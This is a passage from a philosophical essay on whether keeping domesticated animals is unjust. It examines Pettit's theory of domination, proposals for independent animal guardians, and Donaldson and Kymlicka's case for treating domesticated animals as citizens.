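Some of this disagreement is about facts. In *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2021) complain that debates about what matters to animals too often rely on intuition, and they call for measurements comparing captive animals with wild ones. Some evidence about control already exists. *Handling and Training of Wild Animals*, a review of zoo practice, cites several studies showing that animals find having choices rewarding, whether or not they act on them. *A Reexamination of the Relationship between Training Practices and Welfare* links a diminished sense of control to declining health and to stereotypic behaviour, such as repetitive pacing.

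A useful experiment would separate control from the things an animal gets by using it. Suppose two hens live in identical pens with heat lamps. One hen works her lamp with a switch, and the other's lamp goes on and off at the same times, so both get the same warmth. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* defines control as the ability to produce desired results predictably, which only the hen with the switch has. If she turns out calmer and healthier than the other hen, the control itself is doing her good.

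Cochrane could accept that result, because it would show only that control is valuable as a means to calm and health. Healey and Pepper claim that control is also good for an animal apart from its effects, and no measurement of the animal's feelings could confirm or refute that. The experiment would still matter in practice. If hens did much better with the switch, Cochrane would have to ask keepers for many of the same changes as his critics do. If dogs bred for docility showed no preference for control, Healey and Pepper's complaint on the dogs' behalf would look weaker. Browning and Veit concentrate on zoo animals partly because domestication complicates the question, so researchers would have to study hens and dogs separately.

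Evidence that animals value control would not necessarily support abolition either, since keepers can give them more control. *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, for example, mentions sensor-operated showers for elephants and tortoises. Healey and Pepper reply that living with pets requires people to assume and exercise a right to total control. This seems exaggerated, given how little control some people exercise over an outdoor cat. Healey and Pepper could answer that the owner can still lock the cat flap, but then they would be objecting to power she isn't using, which is the subject of Philip Pettit's theory of domination.

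### Whose interests justify the power

Even if Cochrane were right about liberty, the complaint about whose purposes the power serves would stand. Healey and Pepper hold that every subject of a life has moral independence, meaning that her body and actions are not simply available for others to use. Someone who forced you to chop his firewood would wrong you even if he gained more than you lost. From this they derive the Subject-Focused Constraint, which requires people to justify power over others by the interests of those subject to it. The power holder may benefit, but his benefit cannot be part of the justification. The constraint explains why the man who keeps his sister's fee wrongs her.

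Many common reasons for having a pet fail this test, such as wanting company, wanting children to learn about love and death, or wanting to practise caring for something before having a baby. Keeping a hen for her eggs, as our hen's keeper does, fails it too.

Owners will answer that a dog needs someone to take charge of him, since he would otherwise go hungry or wander into traffic. Healey and Pepper respond with the Source Constraint, which says that a person's power over others is not legitimate if she is culpably responsible for the problem it solves for them, even if her power is necessary to solve it.

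Healey and Pepper imagine that Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Three bystanders can save the child, but they must coordinate a complicated rescue, and only Anna knows the area well enough to direct them. They have a duty to follow her orders, because otherwise the child will drown. Yet Anna can't claim that her power over them is legitimate, because she created the need for it. Healey and Pepper argue that pet owners are in a similar position. An owner must look after the dog he has, but people can't defend the institution of pet keeping by pointing to needs it creates.

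The two constraints also explain why someone might take in a rescued hen but refuse to buy a chick. The rescuer takes charge for the hen's sake and did not create her need. In a reply to readers of LSE's article, Healey agrees that rescued pets are often a different case.

No living owner began the domestication of dogs, and most have never bred one. Healey and Pepper compare owners with British and American men in the early nineteenth century, who had not created the institutions that gave men power over women but were responsible for upholding them. The comparison is fair about responsibility, but the remedies differ. Women became freer when men's legal power over them ended, but ending the breeding of pets would not free any dog. A puppy also had no earlier, safer life, unlike the child in the pond.

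Healey and Pepper answer that we should compare pet keeping with a world in which people keep no pets and so no one needs to exercise power over them. But this comparison can't show that any dog has lost something, just as Leslie Stephen's comparison couldn't show that a pig had gained from the demand for bacon. Healey and Pepper would do better to rely on cases like Kavka's, in which the slaveholder wrongs a child who would not have existed without him. The argument then depends on the word "culpably", because the Source Constraint condemns an owner's power only if creating a dependent animal was already wrong.

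### Parents and children

Parents also deliberately create someone helpless and then take charge of her, often because they want a child. If breeders violate the Source Constraint, parents seem to violate it as well. Healey and Pepper reply that parents' power can also be illegitimate. They cite the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks children should have lasting relationships with other caring adults so that parents do not have a "monopoly of care". But they rely mainly on two differences between children and pets.

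One distinction, which Francione also draws, is that children normally outgrow their dependence. Healey and Pepper add that parents have a duty to help them do so. A mother who tried to keep a healthy daughter dependent would certainly wrong her. But this doesn't explain the case of the couple whose daughter will need care all her life. Their authority over her may never end, and few people would call it illegitimate. In his reply to readers, Healey limits the point to children who can become independent, which leaves the couple's case open.

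The other difference is whether people are permitted to create the dependents in the first place. Most of us assume that people may have children, and once the children exist, somebody must look after them. Healey and Pepper neither defend nor deny this permission, but they argue that no similar permission covers breeding dogs, because a puppy is not the product of anyone's procreative rights or right to control her own body. Pepper adds, in a comment on her Justice Everywhere article *The Ethics of Keeping Pets*, that dependence is an unavoidable fact of human life, whereas people could choose not to have pets. But people could also choose not to have children, and she and Healey concede in their paper that the vulnerabilities of childhood are unnecessary in that sense.

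Healey and Pepper are right that a kennel owner's bodily freedom is not at stake when he mates two spaniels. But in the human case, the parents' interests in bodily freedom and in having a family help to justify creating the child, while the child's own interests justify the parents' power over her. A dog breeder can ask us to judge him in the same two steps. To reject this defence, Healey and Pepper would have to show that only an interest as weighty as bodily freedom can justify creating a dependent being, and they do not argue for this. If a lesser interest is enough, provided that the animal will have a good life, a careful breeder might satisfy both constraints.

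### The risks of a loving home

Even if it is permissible to breed a dependent animal, her dependence could still put her in too much danger. Healey and Pepper think only a reason concerning her own interests could justify that danger. They borrow four marks of especially dangerous dependence from the political theorist Robert Goodin. All four apply even to a spaniel whose owner adores her.

| Goodin's mark | The spaniel | What might reduce it |
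|---|---|---|
| One party has much more power | Her owner can shut her in, and she cannot shut him in | A dog flap and a garden |
| The weaker party needs what the relationship provides to protect her vital interests | She needs food, water, company and a vet | Breeding hardier dogs |
| She has no other source of it | She cannot go next door for dinner | Neighbours who share her care |
| The stronger party controls it at his discretion | He decides what she eats and whether she sees a vet | Stricter laws and home inspections |

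The owner's love makes harm less likely, but the spaniel still depends on him continuing to love her, and on whoever takes her in if he dies. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 limits his discretion by making it an offence not to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs, but he can still decide to have her put down.

Some owners do harm their animals. Justice Everywhere reports that the RSPCA, a British animal charity, received more than a million calls to its cruelty line in 2021, though a call is not a confirmed case. It also reports that 46% of pet rabbits in the United Kingdom live without another rabbit, although rabbits are highly social. The rabbit figure is better evidence for Healey and Pepper's view, because many of these owners probably mean no harm and don't know they are causing any.

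Better laws could reduce these risks without ending pet keeping. Healey and Pepper reply that people want to choose their pets, live with them and have them obey, and cannot do this without a lot of discretionary power. But suppose three households shared a dog, any of them could feed her or take her to a vet, and nobody could have her put down without an inspector's agreement. No single owner would then control her access to care. Many people might not want a dog on those terms, but that would not make the terms unjust.

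## Whether kind owners still dominate the animals they keep

Healey and Pepper object to an owner's power to lock the cat flap, even if he never locks it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to explain why unused power might matter. He revived a "republican" tradition, dating back to ancient Rome, in which domination is the main threat to freedom.

### The horse and its reins

Roman republicans considered a slave unfree even if a kind master let him do whatever he liked, because he still acted only with his master's permission. Pettit (2024) agrees in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, and he thinks the same of an employee whose boss can sack her at will but never would.

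His best-known definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes, has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A dog's owner removes an option when he shuts the garden door. He replaces one when he scolds the dog for lying on the sofa, since lying there now brings a scolding, and he misrepresents one when he hides a pill in cheese.

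"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not capricious or unfair. A man who shuts his dog in only for good reasons still has arbitrary power over her if nothing except his own judgement holds him to those reasons. Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled", as Simpson explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). In one of Simpson's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she acts on his terms. If she made him wait out of concern for his health, without being asked to, she would dominate him. Nearly everything a good owner does for a dog resembles the second case.

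Pettit uses the example of a horse on a loose rein to show why unused power matters. Shand (2014), in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, points out that the horse may go where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins again at any moment. Pettit separates two reasons the horse might have for concern. One is the chance that the rider will pull the reins, which may be tiny. The other is that the rider is already able to pull them, which Pettit thinks is objectionable however small the chance.

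Pettit also argues that people can't escape domination by getting used to it. He borrows the argument from Isaiah Berlin, who held that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to enjoy prison. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit denies that people can make themselves free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Dogs are exceptionally good at this, and on this view a spaniel who charms her owner into giving her a splendid life is a clear case of someone who lives by another's favour.

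Nobody can be completely protected from everyone else, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People are free if they can look one another in the eye and others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. The protection should cover basic liberties, such as speaking, moving about and associating with others, but not trivial interference. It can sometimes come from social norms as well as law. A spaniel doesn't pass the test just by gazing at her owner, because the test is about whether she has good reason to fear him, not whether she feels afraid. If he may have her put down whenever he likes, she has a reason, even though she can't know it.

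### Whether freedom can benefit a dog

Pettit uses the horse to represent a human being, and it isn't obvious that his theory covers actual horses. On his account, power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it control it. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen find that his work requires officials to track the interests of those they govern and the governed to be able to challenge officials' decisions. A horse can resist by throwing her rider, but she can't challenge a law on riding. Pettit says a free society should give free status at least to its "adult, able-minded" permanent residents.

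Whether an animal can benefit from freedom is a separate question from whether it can secure freedom. The philosopher Eze Paez addresses the first question in *A republic for all sentients* (2022), summarized in *New publication*, an announcement by GREEA, a Canadian research group in animal ethics. Most animals live on terms that humans impose, and republicans call humans in that condition unfree. But animals may lack free will, and one might doubt that freedom can benefit a being without it. Paez argues that once we understand what makes freedom a desirable property of a choice, we can see that the choices of any sentient agent can have that property too.

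Pettit's own cases make it plausible that animals can be dominated. In one of them, every door in front of you is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them. His power matters because you want to go somewhere, and whether you get there depends on what he wants. This requires you to have desires and be able to act on them, but not to have reflected on them or be able to revise your plan of life. A dog waiting at the garden door is in much the same position. Pettit adds that nobody can be free or unfree to do what she is incapable of doing, so a dog is neither free nor unfree to vote. But she may be unfree to go outside, to greet another dog, or to walk away from a child who is pulling her ears.

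Alasdair Cochrane, who thinks most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, could reply that the dog gains from getting into the garden but gains nothing more from having no doorkeeper. A republican can answer that access is worth more when it doesn't depend on someone's mood, just as a job is worth more with a contract. The dog can have this security without understanding it. But Pettit thinks freedom also gives humans the standing of equals who can respect one another, which a dog probably doesn't care about.

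In the Catalan essay *La defensa dels animals*, Paez (2025) calls animals an oppressed majority whom the left has forgotten, and presents their defence as a republican movement for civil rights. Canavan (2026), in *Interspecies Freedom*, similarly treats freedom as a relation in which humans and other animals can flourish without domination.

### Who could challenge an owner

If animals can benefit from freedom, others will have to secure it for them. Two republican theorists, Frank Lovett and Christian List, drop Pettit's second requirement, which makes this seem easy. They think it is enough that officials track the interests of the governed and that a neutral third party enforces the rules. Animals could have that, since inspectors can enforce a welfare code even if the animals don't understand it.

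Allen and von Essen report an objection from Gwilym Blunt, who argues that an idealized apartheid would pass this test. Its officials would reflect conscientiously on what each race should have, assign unequal rights, and appoint an impartial body to enforce them. Similarly, impartial inspectors who enforced Europe's present rules on enriched cages would leave hens in the cages, so somebody must also be able to challenge the rules.

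Marcel Wissenburg, a political theorist, concludes that animals can't escape domination, though it might be entirely benevolent. Humans can ascribe rights to animals, but animals can't assert those rights against anyone. He therefore thinks a community that includes animals would resemble a feudal order more than a republic, with humans at the top assigning each animal its role and keeping the whole in harmony.

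Allen and von Essen reply that others can contest the rules on an animal's behalf. People already rely on members of parliament to do much of their contesting for them. Animals can't elect anyone, but campaigning organizations can argue for them in public forums. The system would have officials who set animals' rights according to the animals' interests, independent agencies that stop officials from departing from the rules, and advocates who try to change the rules. The advocates would have to defend their claims about what is good for an animal publicly and with evidence, and other people could dispute those claims.

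Their earlier paper, *The Republican Zoopolis* (von Essen and Allen, 2016), applies this approach to Swedish hunters who put out food for wild boar. The hunters say the food saves boar from starving in winter. It also gathers the boar where hunters can shoot them, and hunters who feed boar kill about three times as many as those who don't. Farmers object because the growing herds ruin crops. Von Essen and Allen ask two questions that can't be settled by the hunters' kindness or the farmers' anger: whether the feeding respects the good of the boar, and whether anyone can hold the hunters to account if it doesn't.

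Paez and Magaña (2026), working in the liberal tradition, rely on trustees instead. They adapt John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. They add a phase in which the participants act as trustees for animals and choose fair principles for living with them. They also propose a duty of "diligent trusteeship" in public debate.

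Suppose two spaniels, Bess and Juno, have equally devoted owners. Only her owner's kindness and the ordinary laws against cruelty protect Bess. Juno's owner also answers to an independent guardian, who can visit, order veterinary treatment paid for by a public fund, forbid him to have her put down, and move her to another home. Anyone who thinks the guardian has failed Juno can take the matter to a tribunal.

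| What the owner decides | Bess | Juno |
|---|---|---|
| To go on as before | She has good food and long walks | So does she |
| To feed her a cheaper brand | She gets the cheaper brand | So does she |
| To refuse an operation because of the cost | She goes without, unless refusing breaks the law | The guardian can order it |
| To have her put down before he moves abroad | A willing vet can do it | The guardian forbids it and finds her a home |

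As long as both owners stay devoted, the dogs' days are identical. Pettit's theory implies that Juno is still freer, because her owner could not have her killed even if he came to want it. She can't choose her brand of food, but Pettit would probably regard that as trivial. A guardian would do better to focus on a dog's equivalents of the basic liberties, such as moving about, keeping company with other dogs and getting away from rough handling.

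### Whether the guardian is a new master

Juno's guardian now has power over her too. Pettit faces this problem with the state, because any state strong enough to protect citizens from one another is strong enough to dominate them. His solution is for citizens to control the state through elections, protest and, as a last resort, revolution, but Juno can do none of these things.

Allen and von Essen test their proposal against another imagined apartheid, in which only white people may speak for black people, and the white people sincerely believe they do it well. They think the comparison fails because black people can speak for themselves but aren't allowed to, whereas animals can't contest laws or choose representatives. They add that we accept proxies for people with severe cognitive disabilities without calling it feudalism.

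This is a good reason to think that having a proxy doesn't insult an animal, but it doesn't show that the proxy has no arbitrary power over her. Juno can't complain about her guardian, which makes her more exposed to him even if nobody is to blame for it. Dividing the power helps more. The guardian can forbid Juno's death but can't order it, her owner runs her daily life but can't sell or kill her, and the tribunal can replace either of them. None of them can then seriously harm her simply by deciding to.

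Juno's owner, guardian and tribunal might still dominate her together. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him, though none could do so alone. Even if all three are benevolent, Simpson argues, the slave does as he wants only with their joint permission. We all live among people who could gang up on us, so he concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Pettit answers that a group that might one day form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. The regulars in a café full of hostile racists do dominate a black customer, because each regular knows that the others would back him if he told the customer to get out. If Juno's owner, guardian and tribunal have no such understanding, they don't yet dominate her together, though they might come to, and we can make that unlikely by keeping them independent.

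However, the voters who control her country's legislature already have power over Juno. They are all human and mostly eat animals, and the legislature could abolish guardians next year. No arrangement of proxies can change that. But the same legislature can open a hunting season or allow someone to drain a marsh, so it has this power over wild boar as well as spaniels. If the state's power is a reason to let spaniels die out, it is an equally good reason to let wild boar die out, and hardly anyone thinks boar should die out for that reason.

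### Children, and animals who never find out

Small children also live at the discretion of people they can't control, so perhaps the theory implies, absurdly, that all parents dominate their children. Pettit could avoid this by reserving free status for able-minded adults, but then his theory would give no grounds for objecting to a baby's position in ancient Rome, where the law gave a father the power of life and death over his children. Most fathers never killed a child, but we would still think a baby better placed under modern law, which took this power from kind and cruel fathers alike.

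It seems better for republicans to accept that parents can dominate their children, and to say that parents dominate them much less when courts, teachers and relatives can step in. Nobody concludes from this that people should stop having children. A child can hold her parents to account once she grows up, but a dog can't, so Juno needs her guardian for life. A person with a severe lifelong disability may also need a guardian for life.

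It is harder to show that domination matters to an animal who never suffers from it or learns of it. Pettit says that someone who discovers years later that another person had such power over her will recognize that she was in a bad position at the time. Bess will never discover her owner's power, and the baby whose trustee spends her inheritance will never discover the trustee's, but the baby has lost the money. If Bess's owner stays devoted until she dies of old age, she will have lost nothing through his unused power.

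Pettit's critic Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is inferiority, which arises only when the weaker party registers the other's greater power in some way, such as by submitting to it in fear. He limits his claim to persons, though Pettit quotes him tracing our dislike of inferiority to the "pecking order in other social animals". If his view extended to animals, a dog who cowers when her owner stands up might have a complaint, but a contented hen who has never noticed her keeper's power would not.

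Pettit's claim that power is objectionable even when it is unlikely to be used therefore looks doubtful for animals, because much of its force comes from the standing that humans want among their equals. But the probability of harm is enough to justify Juno's guardian, because owners divorce, lose their jobs, develop dementia and die, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will stop being kind. This complaint is weaker than Pettit's complaint about power over humans, since it would weaken further as owners became more reliable, but it still gives the law a reason to restrain devoted owners as well as negligent ones.

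### Accountable breeding

A guardian can make custody much less dominating, but domestication also requires breeding. Choosing which puppies will exist does not interfere with the puppies' choices, because they do not exist yet. It can interfere with the parents' choices, since a breeder may confine them together or keep them apart, but a guardian could limit this.

Breeding for docility is more troubling to a republican. Docile dogs, like the landlord's uncomplaining tenants, rarely show that they object, and Juno's guardian has little besides such signs to guide him when he argues on her behalf. Republicans therefore have their own reason to prefer animals who pull away from a hand they dislike, even if such animals are harder to keep. But breeders could select for this trait, so the objection doesn't require them to stop breeding.

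Under Pettit's theory, domestication is unjust only when owners are unaccountable, as nearly all owners are, including the kindest. To be accountable, the hen's keeper would have to let someone else stop him from killing her when she no longer lays, and a guardian who took her interests seriously would stop him. He could probably keep eating her eggs, but few commercial egg farms could stay in business under those rules.

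## Domesticated animals as co-citizens

An independent guardian could stop the hen's keeper from killing her, but he would be enforcing rules that humans had made. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think this would leave her a ward in other people's society. In *Zoopolis* they argue that it is her society too, and that she should be a citizen of it.

### Citizens, sovereigns and denizens

Dogs descend from wolves and can suffer much as wolves do, so Donaldson and Kymlicka say both have the same basic rights, including rights to life and liberty. But most of us think people owe food and vaccinations to dogs but not to wolves. Donaldson and Kymlicka explain this difference by how the animals relate to human society, and propose a different political status for each of three groups of animals.

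Domesticated animals would be citizens, while wild animals who live apart from people would have sovereignty, meaning that their communities could run their own lives on their own territory. Bailey explains that people would have to do more than leave these animals alone. They would have to stop expanding their settlements, restore habitats and build wildlife corridors across roads. They could help wild animals, but only in ways that preserved the animals' independence. In Meijer's interview with her, *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson says she has since dropped the word "sovereignty" because some readers took it as a defence of the modern nation state. She now speaks of collective self-government.

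Pigeons, rats, squirrels and urban foxes live among people without belonging to their society. Donaldson and Kymlicka call them liminal animals and propose treating them as denizens, with a right to live where they do but without the full benefits and duties of citizens. Under this proposal, a city could not exterminate its pigeons but would not have to protect them from hawks.

In *Political Animals*, a review of the book, Grandjean (2014) doubts that these groups are clear enough to justify different duties. He asks whether ants are wild or liminal, and whether people must treat bedbugs as they treat pigeons. Bedbugs would be fellow citizens if domestication meant only evolving in a human-made environment. Donaldson and Kymlicka avoid this result by reserving citizenship for animals that humans have confined and selectively bred, and by giving rights only to sentient animals. Feral cats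 and escaped pigs remain harder to place than hens and sheep, which clearly qualify.

### Why domesticated animals count as members

Donaldson and Kymlicka start from the claim that domesticated animals already belong to our political communities in practice, because they live there and humans govern them (quoted in *Citizenship*, a 2014 law blog post). Humans brought these animals in by taking their ancestors from the wild, breeding them to need care and putting them to work.

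Humans also took away domesticated animals' other ways of living. In *Political Animals*, an essay about their 2025 book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that little unsettled land remains, that wild animals have rights to it, and that domesticated animals have lost the traditions that let their ancestors survive without people. A society that has done this to a group owes its members equal standing, as with freed slaves, and citizenship is the usual legal way to give it.

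This argument would apply even to a hen who hatches tomorrow, because it doesn't depend on showing that domestication took something from her. Similarly, a child born into a low caste never had another life to lose, but her society still owes her equal standing because of how it treats her now.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory makes an animal's rights depend on more than her needs. Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, calls it "political in the wrong way" because it departs from the view that rights rest on interests. Suppose a car breaks the legs of a dog and a fox on the same street. They need a vet equally, but only the dog could claim treatment as a citizen. Donaldson and Kymlicka can answer that states treat people this way too, since a citizen with kidney disease can usually claim years of public treatment that a tourist with the same disease cannot. Anyone who thinks this is unfair to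 the tourist will probably think it is unfair to the fox as well.

Membership seems to add most to an animal's rights when no urgent need is at stake. A well-fed dog may soon recover after her owner sells her away from her companion, but Kymlicka and Donaldson give her a right to an individual identity, which includes her place among family and friends. They also give domesticated animals a right to stay in the community, and cite the forced "rewilding" of Heck cattle in the Netherlands as an eviction that citizenship would forbid.

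### How dependent agency is supposed to work

In Bailey's account of the theory, citizenship has three functions. It gives someone the right to live in a country, makes their interests count towards the public good, and entitles them to take part in making the laws. A baby who can't vote or argue still benefits from the first two, and a hen could too.

Taking part in lawmaking is harder. Donaldson and Kymlicka say it requires three capacities: having a good of one's own and being able to communicate it, complying with social norms, and helping to author those norms. They think domesticated animals have all three if we accept dependent agency, which is the ability to express and pursue one's own good with help from others who know one well.

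They take the idea from disability theory. Suppose a man who cannot speak turns his wheelchair towards the door each afternoon. His carer works out that he wants to be outdoors before dusk and persuades the day centre to change its timetable. The timetable changed because of what he wanted and because somebody who knew him could tell, even though he did not argue for it. A keeper could do the same for a hen who keeps leaving a draughty perch.

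As evidence that domesticated animals can comply with norms, Kymlicka and Donaldson describe cows and horses who take care not to tread on cats and chickens, and dogs in city parks who learn not to lunge at joggers or steal from picnics. Parents of students at Green Mountain College trusted its two enormous oxen, Bill and Lou, not to crush their children. None of these animals reflects on the rules, but Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that people seldom do either, since most of us refrain from assaulting strangers without considering it. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) add in *Scale Political* that a dog who plays too roughly will apologize so that the game can go on, which suggests that she recognizes a norm rather than just acting from habit. The evidence is much better for dogs, horses and cattle than for hens, who may keep order among themselves without following any rule they share with people.

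The capacity to help author norms is the most doubtful. According to Bailey, Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish micro agency from macro agency. A dog exercises micro agency when she chooses which path to take on her walk. She would exercise macro agency by choosing how to live and whether to live with people at all. They complain that people often point to animals' micro agency to excuse denying them macro agency. The remedy is to offer animals real alternatives and watch what they do, so that they can "vote with their feet".

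But someone has to interpret what a dependent animal wants. Kymlicka and Donaldson take Bill's refusal to plough with another ox to mean that he wanted to retire alongside Lou. He might equally have disliked the new ox. The college could have found out by offering him lighter work that he could do alone, or a different partner. Instead it claimed to know that moving to a sanctuary would stress the oxen so much that killing them was better. As Kymlicka and Donaldson say, this interpretation was plainly self-serving. A kinder interpretation can also be wrong, so animals with dependent agency need interpreters who test their guesses and have nothing to gain from the answer.

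A hen could be a citizen even if she were not a political agent. *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* challenges the assumption, shared by both sides of the debate, that citizens must be political agents. It argues that modern democracies do not require this in practice. The hen would still have the right to stay and to have her interests counted, which is far more than hens have now.

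### What animal citizens would receive and owe

Puppies would have a right to learn, without violence, how to live among people, much as children have a right to schooling. In return, dogs would have a duty of civility, which includes not biting or jumping up at people. Some animal rights theorists consider such training oppressive. Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that wolves and primates also teach their young restraint, and that any shared life requires it. Their test is whether the rules let all members flourish. Today's rules fail it, since people punish animals for small nuisances while ignoring the far greater burdens people impose on animals.

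Animal citizens could also use public space unless they would do harm there. A town could keep dogs away from nesting birds, but it would need a reason to ban dogs from every bus. The hen's keeper would need a reason for his fence, such as protecting her from foxes.

Society would have to protect its animal members from fire, flood, disease and predators as well as from cruelty. When officials evacuated New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, they told residents to leave their pets behind, and many refused to go. A later federal law required emergency services to train and equip themselves to rescue companion animals, but it left out farm and laboratory animals. Citizenship would protect all of these animals and also give them health care. Kymlicka and Donaldson cite a small British party that promised an "NHS for animals" in the 2010 election. No country could afford this for the tens of billions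 of animals that farms now breed each year, but farms breed them mainly for slaughter, and the number would fall steeply if slaughter ended.

Animals could work on the same fair terms that Donaldson and Kymlicka would offer oxen. San Francisco's airport, for example, hired goats to clear vegetation to prevent fires, partly because mowers would have harmed rare wild animals there. Donaldson and Kymlicka think many social animals enjoy being skilled and useful, so barring them from all work would exclude them from part of social life.

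Diet would cause more trouble. In a passage that Grandjean quotes, Donaldson and Kymlicka deny that dogs and cats have a right to food that requires killing other animals. Dogs can live on a well-designed plant-based diet, but cats normally get essential nutrients from meat, so their keepers would have to rely on supplements, eggs or perhaps meat grown from cells.

Animals would have a right to reproduce, limited by what they owe to their offspring and to other citizens. Since a ewe cannot decide how many lambs to have, people would have to set the limit for her. Local and national public bodies would represent animals' interests in government decisions that affect them.

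### When people could take eggs or wool

Under the general test, as Grandjean summarizes it, people may use animal products only in ways that fit the animal's standing as a full member, do not keep her permanently subordinate, and allow her to lead a full life that suits her.

Suppose our hen and her five companions become citizens. Their keeper may not slaughter them, so he must feed them after they stop laying. Taking an infertile egg that a hen has walked away from does not harm her. If she becomes broody and sits on her eggs, he should leave her alone, or at least find out what happens when he does. Breeders have raised a modern hen's output to around 300 eggs a year, which drains her of calcium, so he must also supplement her diet and avoid buying high-output strains. She must get the same food and veterinary care whether or not she lays.

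He can meet all these conditions with the hens he already has. Meeting them while keeping a steady supply of eggs is harder, because he must replace old hens with new ones and about half of all chicks are male. As an illustration, if each hen lays 250 eggs a year for three years and then lives five more years without laying, he needs two new hens every year to keep six laying.

| Arrangement | Birds he must feed | Eggs per bird per year |
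|---|---|---|
| He kills hens after three years and keeps no males | 6 | 250 |
| He keeps hens for life and hatches no males | 16 | about 94 |
| He keeps hens and their brothers for life | 32 | about 47 |

If the hens' brothers are included, each egg requires more than five times as much feed, and sixteen cockerels may not live peacefully together. The keeper would also be hatching two hens a year to supply his breakfast eggs. Kymlicka and Donaldson criticize welfare scientists for assuming that pigs exist to produce bacon and then asking only how to make this less stressful. The same criticism would apply to hatching hens to meet demand for eggs. On their view, people could eat the eggs of hens who were there anyway, but could not base the number of hens on how many eggs they wanted.

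Taking wool from sheep who already exist is easier to justify. A sheep with a heavy fleece may overheat or become infested with maggots if nobody shears her, so shearing is part of her medical care, and using the wool does her no further harm. The shearer must work slowly enough not to cut or frighten her, and at the time of year that is best for her rather than the most profitable. He must also shear old ewes whose fleeces are worthless. But these sheep need shearing because breeders selected them for wool, and some other breeds shed their own coats. Someone who bred for still heavier fleeces would be creating a need in order to profit from meeting it. Milk would be harder to justify, because a cow must calve before she gives any.

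The philosopher Josh Milburn thinks a just society could organize more production than this. His book *Food, Justice, and Animals* (2023), which Biro (2025) reviews with two others in *Postanthropocentric Political Theories*, defends a food system that respects animals' rights without being vegan. Milburn accepts that people must not kill sentient animals for food or make them suffer, but he argues that this still allows invertebrates that feel nothing, meat grown from cells, milk proteins made by microbes, and eggs from hens who live under strict protection. Many people care about eating such foods, and he thinks the state should not deny them foods that can be produced without wronging anyone.

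His case is strongest for milk proteins made by microbes, since no animal has to supply them and demand can grow without anyone breeding more cows. Eggs from protected hens would be expensive, as the table suggests. A company selling them would always gain by choosing hens who laid more and died sooner, so inspectors would have to guard against this every year.

### From representation to participation

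Many writers who want politics to take account of animals, including Alasdair Cochrane and Robert Garner, think it is enough for human decision-makers to consider animals' interests. In *Animal Agora*, named for the public square of an ancient Greek city, Donaldson (2020) argues that domesticated animals must take part in politics themselves. She explores two ways to arrange this. People could give animals more voice in the places and roles they already occupy, such as a dog's household, or free them to enter a revived public commons, where citizens of different species would have unplanned encounters.

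In *Realizing Interspecies Democracy*, a discussion with Vink and Gagnon, Donaldson also proposes formally involving animals in political institutions. By 2025 she and Kymlicka had made the agora central to their account of citizenship. They think animals do politics through experience, and give the example of a troop of olive baboons whose domineering males died of tuberculosis. The survivors adopted more tolerant ways, and males who joined later learned them, so the change outlasted all the original survivors. The group found itself in a different situation, preferred it and kept it going, though no baboon had proposed the change.

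A village applying this might open a common to its sheep, dogs and people, and put up shelters in several places. If the sheep avoided the shelter beside the football pitch, the village would move it. Some farmed animal sanctuaries already do roughly this, for instance by enlarging a pond after watching how the animals use it.

In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck accepts that humans and animals can share power on this small scale but denies that it makes the animals equal citizens of a state. Animals cannot take part in the parliaments and courts that decide what powers a village common has. Human citizens have an equal say at every level from town to nation, whereas the sheep would have one only at the lowest, under laws that others could change.

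Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that the agora cannot replace larger institutions, which have different tasks. The national parliament would still decide whether slaughter was legal, which matters more to a sheep than where the shelter stands. She would need human representatives at that level, as she would under the theories of Cochrane and Garner. Participation improves her representation by giving the representatives better evidence of what she wants, but it does not make her their political equal.

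In *Political Animals*, GLOBALCIT's online debate about the book, Paola Cavalieri doubts that the conditions for an interspecies agora exist, since public opposition to factory farming has not stopped it. This is a reason to work on ending slaughter first, but not an objection to the agora as an aim.

### Whether a cat can have duties

Grandjean's main objection is that citizens must respect one another's rights, which requires both an awareness of norms and an ability to answer for oneself. Animals cannot answer for themselves. He asks whether Donaldson and Kymlicka would make criminals of cats who kill mice. If animals had such duties, we would do them violence by demanding what they could never give. If they had none, he thinks, calling them citizens would make the word meaningless. He adds that showing how clever and sociable animals are misses the point, because what they lack is responsibility,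 a lack he calls their "irreducible innocence".

Kymlicka and Donaldson's examples of careful oxen and savvy dogs don't fully meet this objection. A dog can learn not to steal a picnic without being answerable for stealing it. Their better reply is that some human citizens are innocent in the same way. Grandjean allows for a capacity that is still "in the making", which covers small children, but some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to answer for what they do. They are still citizens, and including them has not made citizenship meaningless. They have a right to live in their country and a claim on its government, and nobody prosecutes them for what they could not understand.

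Grandjean is right that the cat has done nothing wrong, and it would be clearer not to speak of her duties. Her keeper has a duty to the mice, who as denizens have a right not to be killed by members of his household. He might keep her indoors at night or build her an enclosure. He would be restricting her liberty to protect others, as a hospital may restrict an infectious patient who is not to blame for being ill. In return, he would owe her as much freedom and amusement as he could provide.

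### Whether citizens would still be servants

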